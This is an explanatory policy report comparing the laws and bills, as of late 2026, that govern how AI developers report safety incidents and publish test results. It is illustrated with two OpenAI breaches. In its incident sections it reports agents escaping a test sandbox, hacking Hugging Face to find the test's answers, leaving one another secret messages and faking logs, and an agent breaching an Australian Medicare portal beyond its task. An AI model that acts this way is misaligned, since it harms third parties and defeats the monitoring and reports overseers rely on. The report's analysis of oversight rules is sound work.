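# Binding rules on how AI developers and government evaluators handle safety findings

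## What a safety finding is, who holds it, and what makes a rule binding

AI developers test their systems for danger, and so do outside auditors, research groups and a few government bodies. Their findings are the main evidence for deciding whether a system is safe enough to build, release or keep running. Most of that evidence originates inside the company that built the system. A growing set of laws governs whether the company has to record it, whom the company has to tell, and whether anyone can make the company change its plans.

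In the United States, those laws come from the states. As of 5 December 2026, no federal statute on the safety of frontier AI (the largest and most capable models) is in force, though several bills would create one. Federal policy rests mostly on executive orders and on what the companies have agreed to do.

A safety finding is any result of a test, audit, investigation or incident that bears on the danger an AI system poses, such as a test result that shows a dangerous capability. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with cyber capabilities that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls unprecedented. He says a remarkable shift in the Trump administration's statements on AI risk began with that announcement, which suggests that a finding can change what a government says about AI risk once people outside the company know of it.

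Safety findings also come from tests that go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The agent was supposed to attempt advanced hacking only within an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

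An auditor's objection also counts as a safety finding. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and an outside auditor reads the test records and concludes that the testers gave up too early to know. There is now less reason to trust the claim, even though nothing bad has happened and no test has come back positive. This is probably the easiest kind of finding to lose, because it is one expert's judgment in a memo and the developer can always answer it with another expert's.

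Most laws cover much less than this. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require companies to report certain incidents, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The bill may well not cover the breach that prompted it. California's law has a similar but narrower gap. As Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a model that deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception has not caused a reportable incident.

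### From the test to the decision

A finding can pass through five steps, and it can stop at any of them: someone makes it, records it, reports it to an authority, publishes it, and acts on it.

When a test shows that a model can break into hospital software, the developer has almost complete control over how that finding is made. It owns the model and decides which tests to run and how much effort to put into them. An outside evaluator has only the access the developer grants. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, tries to set a minimum for this access. Kodama and Chen note that it recommends at least twenty business days before release, and that access may extend to versions of the model with few safeguards. Government evaluators also depend on the developer. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI-testing centre, cannot require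 developers to provide a model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for government access of up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, but only if the developer agrees.

Whoever runs a test holds the record of it. After an internal test, only the developer has the logs, the transcripts and the memo explaining them. An outside evaluator has its own notes, subject to the terms of its contract on keeping them.

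Regulators usually learn of safety findings from the developer. The company first decides whether an event meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident, which it must report, and the regulator learns of the event only if the company decides that it does. In California, these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Findings can also come out through employees, but speaking up is risky for them, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three staff members shows. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, one of the three told reporters that they had lost their jobs for putting safety first.

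Publication is a separate decision, and different people make it. The developer writes the transparency report that accompanies a new model. An outside evaluator can publish if its contract allows it. A government evaluator needs the consent of its political superiors, and the suspension of CAISI's public reports shows that they can withhold it. A regulator may hold a report that the public never sees.

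The last step is to act on the finding. Anthropic recently put off the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve the model's alignment. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident lay behind the delay. Anthropic was free to decide otherwise. Florida is trying to take that kind of choice away from OpenAI by seeking to bar it from developing new models without independent guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

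So the developer controls most steps in handling a safety finding by default. Rules matter to the extent that they take some of those steps out of its sole control, and they vary greatly in how firmly they do so.

### What binds and what does not

A company policy binds only the staff who work under it, and the company that enforces it can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic could adopt the longer wait on its own, but it would presumably lose ground to rivals that did not, which is a decent argument for applying the rule to every company.

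Companies that make voluntary pledges also face outside pressure to keep them. On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A signatory that walks away faces embarrassment and perhaps anger from the White House, but the accord sets no penalty that a court could impose. Amodei welcomed the accord but said its weakness is that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to put the public in danger.

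Still, pledges can take effect faster than legislation. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December, three months after the signing, to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills now before Congress, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Developers can also face practical pressure to act well before the law requires it. According to the same article, a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

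A court can enforce a contract or testing agreement, but only if one of the parties asks it to. An evaluator that was promised four weeks of access and got one can sue or, more likely, walk away, but the public can do neither. The parties can also amend or end the agreement under its own terms. The agreement that secures an evaluator's access often also contains a confidentiality clause that keeps the evaluator's findings private.

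An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can oblige a private company only where a statute already gives the president that power, and the president or a successor can cancel it with a signature. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His own June 2026 order disclaims any power to impose mandatory licensing.

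Agency rules bind companies if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. The agency enforces them through fines or orders. It normally needs a new public rulemaking to cancel a rule, although a court or Congress can also strike one down. A policy statement carries much less weight. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

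Statutes are the most binding kind of rule, and their text names the enforcer. Under California's SB 53, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a company as "large" at $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The federal bills would set much higher penalties. According to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier oversight, would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk and would set civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobedience.

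Only a legislature can repeal a statute, though a court can strike it down and Congress can preempt a state's law, meaning that federal law displaces it. Political pressure can also lead legislators to replace a law or weaken a bill. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending and before any court had ruled. California's SB 53 lost some of its force before it passed. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the concessions to opponents, including removing mandatory independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

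A statute can also give legal force to weaker instruments, such as company policies. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and makes failure to follow that plan a violation. This makes the company's policy legally enforceable, although the company still writes it.

### The laws and bills as of December 2026

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier-safety laws (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). All three use a revenue test only for the heavier tier of duties they place on "large" developers. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with a June draft in Congress, which would have exempted every company with revenue of $50 million or less.

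At the federal level there are only proposals. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has since reworked it, and that the other, Republican Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes. In early December, Targeted News Service carried the sponsors' announcements of the two newest proposals, the MONITOR Act and the draft text of the SAFE AI Act.

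| Instrument | Who or what it covers | Date | Legal status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | September 2025 (signature) | In force since January 2026 | Kodama and Chen |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as SB 53 | December 2025 (signature) | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Kodama and Chen |
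| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; revenue test for "large" ones only | 2026 | State law by September 2026 | Saxena; FPF |
| EU AI Act, frontier provisions | Models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, barring a waiver | August 2025 (start of duties) | Binding; enforcement due from August 2026 | Kodama and Chen |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI; Meta declined | July 2025 (publication) | Voluntary to sign; one way to show compliance with the Act | Kodama and Chen |
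| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Developers training models above 10^26 operations | 23 July 2026 | House bill, in committee | LegiScan; Broadband Breakfast |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Frontier developers; adds audit and disclosure duties on AI that helps build new AI | 19 November 2026 | Summary only as of 29 November | Lau and colleagues; Broadband Breakfast |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, which would need approval before release | 3 December 2026 | Senate bill | Hashim and colleagues; Targeted News Service |
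| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, before internal or external deployment | 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues; Targeted News Service |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before | 23 July 2026 | House bill, in committee | Broadband Breakfast |
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models, as Commerce Department rules would define them | 10 November 2026 | House bill, in committee | MeriTalk |

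The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers smaller models. California's law applies once a company has begun training a large enough model, while the Kill Switch Act applies based on what a system earned the year before. A model still in the laboratory has earned nothing, so the Act would not cover it, even though many findings arise at that stage.

None of the federal bills is close to passage. They lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56-to-44 Senate majority is short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

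California recently enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would go further by adding state safety standards and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

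Versions of the FRONTIER Act differ on whether such state laws would survive. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as a setback for the industry's campaign for a single national standard. The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place. Under any such rule, somebody has to decide whether a given state law is more protective, which could be hard if, for example, the state requires faster reports about a narrower class of incidents.

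## Duties to report safety incidents to the authorities

California's SB 53 already required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. But Mission Local reports that a state official concluded the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Some other laws and bills define an incident more broadly and would have covered the hack. They also differ in when the reporting deadline starts to run, who receives the report and what the penalty is for failing to report.

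### What counts as an incident

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list the same four reporting triggers in nearly the same words. The California wording below comes from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before it passed. The federal wording comes from the July bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website.

| Trigger | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Must someone come to harm? |
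|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of model weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury" | The same acts, with no further condition | SB 53: death or injury. FRONTIER: no |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Identical wording | Both: yes, but property damage can be enough |
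| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | "Loss of control of such model" | SB 53: death or injury. FRONTIER: no |
| Deception | A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Nearly identical wording | Both: no, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

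Both texts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The authorities would almost certainly learn of a disaster on that scale without a company's report.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to tell the federal government, but SB 53 would require no report until the theft had caused "death or bodily injury."

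California's legislators narrowed the triggers for reporting before passing the bill. The committee's analysis lists this change among the concessions to opponents, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* sums up the result as "no harm, no need to report".

The narrowing also weakens SB 53's emergency rule. A developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But if an escaped model threatens a hospital's power supply and has hurt nobody, that is not a critical safety incident unless the model has also deceived its developer. So the deadline will mostly apply after someone has been killed or injured.

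Deception is the only one of California's reporting triggers that can cover a near miss. Even then, the developer must first judge whether the deceptive behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and has an interest in deciding that it does not.

The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so it is hard to tell whether a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder counts. If the term is read broadly, the Commerce Department could receive thousands of trivial reports.

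Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June 2026, is more specific than the EU Code of Practice about which model behavior must be reported. Companies would have to report models that attempt to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). They would also have to report unauthorized access to weights, and chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats to public safety. The EU Code sorts incidents by type of harm and has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, alongside deaths and damage to health or property.

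### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, starting when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If an engineer notices on Monday that a test agent is sending traffic to an outside server, and the security team confirms on Friday that the agent has escaped, the company can argue under SB 53 that it discovered the incident on Friday. Under the FRONTIER Act, Monday's facts may well be enough to start the 72 hours, and the report would then be due on Thursday, before the confirmation.

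The FRONTIER Act drops this stricter test for incidents that threaten life, even though speed matters most for them. The 24-hour deadline for reporting such an incident starts only when the developer "discovers" it.

New York's RAISE Act will also allow 72 hours. Moran's bill would give companies seven days from discovery, and the AI Kill Switch Act 15 days. Kodama and Chen set out the EU Code's deadlines, which are two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadline is longer for a death than for a cybersecurity breach, perhaps because it takes longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

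A report filed soon after an incident can contain very little. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The EU Code requires much more follow-up. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. This seems the better design, since a company rarely understands an incident within days of finding it.

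California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports from developers and the public through a portal that its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Reports under the EU Code go to the European AI Office.

Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Under Moran's bill, they would go to the Commerce Department, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal rule at least as strict as the state's, and developers could then comply with the federal rule instead.

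SB 53's penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but that clause sets no fine if they fail to do so. The FRONTIER Act would penalize any frontier developer up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A large developer that filed 30 days late would therefore risk at most $1 million in California and up to $30 million under the federal bill. The US Attorney General could sue to collect the penalties, as could any state attorney general who had opted in, but a federal suit would pause a state suit over the same violations.

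### Two OpenAI breaches under six sets of rules

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safety filters for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and had confined the models to a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

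California later sued. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state Attorney General's Office says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces how the two companies then made the incident public.

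The Australian breach happened earlier but became public later. An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had known about the breach for weeks when it emailed the government. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days between the breach and the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

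| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | Tom's Hardware; Information Age |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | California Attorney General's Office |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | Lau and colleagues |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Lau and colleagues |
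| 10 August | A California official tells a hearing that the Hugging Face attack was below the reporting threshold | Mission Local |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare breach | Information Age |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | Information Age |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a disclosure framework and six incident reports, with no apparent mention of Medicare | Tom's Hardware |
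| 19 September | The Australian prime minister's office learns of the breach | Information Age |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | KBIA |

The deadlines below are calculated as if all these laws and bills had been in force at the time. They run from the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned of each breach: 21 July for Hugging Face and 12 August for Medicare.

| Rule | Recipient | Was a Hugging Face report due? | Was a Medicare report due? |
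|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No, in the state's view; otherwise by 5 August | No; otherwise by 27 August |
| RAISE Act | New York State | Probably not, if its triggers match California's; otherwise by 24 July | Probably not; otherwise by 15 August |
| EU Code | European AI Office | Probably, by 26 July | Doubtful; otherwise by 17 August |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Very likely, by 24 July | Arguably, by 15 August |
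| Moran's bill | Commerce Department | Very likely, by 28 July | Arguably, by 19 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal authorities | Probably not, because of its exemption for structured testing; otherwise by 5 August | Probably not, for the same reason; otherwise by 27 August |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold". He was plainly right about loss of control, since nobody died or was injured, but the case is less clear for deception. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This behavior looks a lot like subverting the developer's monitoring.

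SB 53's deception trigger excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's article treats OpenAI's evaluation as expressly excluded, but OpenAI had designed it to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, and Snow spoke before the researchers published. Even so, there is a respectable argument that OpenAI owed California a report once it knew about the logs.

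Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the autonomous cyber attack that OpenAI disclosed must be reported depends on what "loss of control" means. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticized the phrase, arguing that the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had assigned them, with access OpenAI had given them for it. A company could make the same argument to avoid filing a report. OpenAI would struggle to make it now, because California says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

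The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period might also have started well before 21 July. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. If those facts were enough for a reasonable belief, the period could have ended before the agents reached Hugging Face.

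OpenAI has signed the EU Code, and breaking into another company's servers is presumably a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Code's duty to report may not cover the unreleased model involved, since the AI Act applies to models deployed in the EU. Even if it does, the deadline would have fallen just before enforcement was due to begin in August.

The Medicare breach is harder to classify. The agent did things nobody had asked it to do, but the effects were small, so a company could dispute whether it had lost control and whether the breach was serious. Even a report filed on time under any of the American rules would have gone to American authorities, not to the Australian government. California can forward incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the statute does not list foreign governments or the victims of an incident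 as recipients.

A shorter reporting deadline would also have reduced only part of the 84-day delay. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, which it found only through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so reducing that part of the delay would take better monitoring.

OpenAI attributed the other 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A 72-hour rule is meant to prevent such delays by requiring a first report while the investigation is still going on.

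OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A law that named a recipient with a staffed reporting channel would probably have saved most of that time.

### Filings and enforcement so far

Very little is known about what developers have filed in California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also noted that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. A lack of reports would therefore not show whether developers were complying. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary of incidents in 2027.

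The main enforcement action so far rests on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants civil penalties and a court order to change the company's practices. He is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from those practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

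California's suit against OpenAI shows that the reporting duty had missed many incidents. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office, which was investigating it, of more than 80 incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than either OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. The complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state.

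If all 80 incidents had met SB 53's definition and OpenAI had reported none of them, its fines could have reached about $80 million. Probably few or none met the definition, so raising the maximum fine would achieve little unless the legislature also widened the definition. In *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Chen (2026) reported in August that the company had asked the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards.

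In a separate allegation, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI may have breached SB 53 by releasing models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In Europe, the AI Office does not appear to have taken any public action over a late or missing incident report. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old. Australia has no AI safety statute yet, though the government plans to introduce one in 2027. Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach is considering whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

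### Whether reports should be confidential

The public will not see the incident reports that developers file in California, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, with no end date. The annual summary will be anonymized, so, as CalMatters points out, the public will not learn which models pose a threat. The FRONTIER Act would work similarly, with an anonymized annual report to Congress and the president starting in 2028.

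Anonymized totals have a serious drawback. A hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its network would want to know if the developer's agents had escaped three times that year, but it couldn't learn this from an anonymized total. California already requires companies to disclose data breaches to the public, as KQED's article notes, but no equivalent requirement exists for an AI model that breaks out of a test.

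The argument for keeping reports secret is that companies report more when a report cannot embarrass them. This applies even when reporting is mandatory, because the developer decides whether an incident meets the definition and will read the definition more narrowly if reporting brings bad publicity. OpenAI's experience gives the argument some support. The company published accounts of its own incidents, and NPR reports that California used them in its lawsuit. A rival that had not disclosed the same behaviour would have given the state less evidence.

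SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but does not protect companies from lawsuits. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, can still obtain the reports and pass them on to other agencies. This confidentiality gives a company reason to be more candid if it mainly fears bad publicity, but little reason if it is afraid of being sued.

Secrecy is easier to justify while a vulnerability remains open. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a way into a government server, and publishing it that day would have encouraged others to try it. The agency also wanted OpenAI to say nothing publicly unless both agreed. The security reason for secrecy largely disappeared once the agency had taken the portal offline.

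Delaying publication would therefore protect most of what needs protecting. OpenAI's framework already works roughly this way. The company says it will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Incidents that affect third parties take longer, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". A law could set a similar schedule with firm deadlines and require that the developer be named, while still letting the state withhold technical details that would help an attacker.

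## Duties to publish test results truthfully and submit to audit

Incident reports cover only what has gone wrong, but most safety findings come from routine tests. Separate rules govern how much a developer must reveal about these findings.

California requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, and a transparency report with each new model. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The FRONTIER Act would copy these requirements almost clause for clause, while the EU Code relies mainly on one long report to the regulator.

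| Layer | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect their models and govern themselves | Signatories give it to the AI Office, and publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce risk | Large developers publish much the same; the Commerce Department sets minimum contents |
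| Report on each model | Every frontier developer publishes basic facts; large ones add risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Signatories send it to the AI Office by the time of release, with their reasons for judging the risk acceptable | Every frontier developer publishes the basic facts and any risk assessments made under its framework |
| Summary on internal use | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No separate summary | Large developers, every three months or on a schedule the Commerce Department accepts |

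The framework matters most, because it determines what the other documents contain. If a framework commits the developer to only one test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the transparency report need only give the result of that test. The developer can also change the framework, but it must publish a justification within 30 days of a major change. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 also requires a yearly review, but the developer conducts it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements should rule out the emptiest frameworks, but a developer could probably still set a danger threshold that no model would ever reach.

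Unlike the two American texts, the EU Code requires developers to explain in a model report why they think the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margin is left, and what would invalidate that judgment. A reader who learns that a model solved 40 per cent of the problems in a virology test, for example, can't do much with that number without knowing what score would have stopped the release. Signatories must also attach any reports by outside evaluators, or explain why they used none. However, the public sees a summary at most.

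SB 53's transparency reports probably require little extra work from developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a developer complies if it includes the required information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly finds that, across the states, modest bills that mirror industry practice became law and more ambitious ones failed. Under SB 53, however, a false claim in a system card can now break the law.

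Neither SB 53 nor the federal FRONTIER Act requires a public report while a model stays inside the company, which is why both call for a confidential summary. SB 53 covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter might argue that it had nothing to send. The FRONTIER Act requires a summary of "an assessment", which makes that argument harder. The federal bill would also let a developer delay its public report when it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The Commerce Department would get the report immediately, but the developer could withhold it from the public for as long as the deployment stayed confidential.

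### False statements and redactions

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large frontier developers to make such statements about their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025). Legislators added this exception late, and the California Assembly analysis lists it as a concession.

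In the earlier example, a developer claims its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, though its testers gave up too early to know. The exception probably applies if everyone at the company believed the result, but the statement looks much less reasonable if the company's own biologists had warned that the test was too short. A case would therefore depend on internal memos, which the state can use only if the company has kept them.

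The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower. It applies only to the transparency report, and only to a developer that "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. If an executive told a newspaper that a model had passed every safety test when it had failed half, this ban would not apply, though consumer-protection or securities law might. The bill's good-faith exception adds very little, since it is hard to act in good faith while saying something you know to be false. The words "false impression" are useful because they could cover a report that lists three outside evaluators but omits that one of them objected to the release. For the confidential summary, an older federal statute already makes it a crime to knowingly give the government false information on a material point.

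A developer can also mislead by leaving things out, and both texts allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer has to describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal. In California the developer keeps the full version, so an official who suspects an excessive redaction has to obtain the original. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy, which seems clearly better.

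But the federal bill adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" as a ground for redaction. A safety report consists largely of descriptions of such mechanisms, so a broad reading would let a company black out most of the document.

### How well developers have complied

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of whether developers have followed their frameworks since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Midas Project has alleged that OpenAI released models without the promised risk assessments, but that allegation concerns only one company, and no court has ruled on it.

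The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade companies across six domains. Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in five domains. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader set of tests and varied use of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

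These grades measure safety practice rather than legal compliance, and the two can differ because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. Still, xAI received a failing grade even though it had signed the EU Code's safety provisions. This is some evidence that signing did not lead to good practice, at least before the EU's enforcement powers began in August.

An outsider can check whether a company published a report on time and whether it covers the tests that the framework promised, but not whether the staff ran those tests properly. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 mainly for this gap, since the law requires companies to disclose their intentions but does not verify compliance. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required audits.

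### Two kinds of outside check

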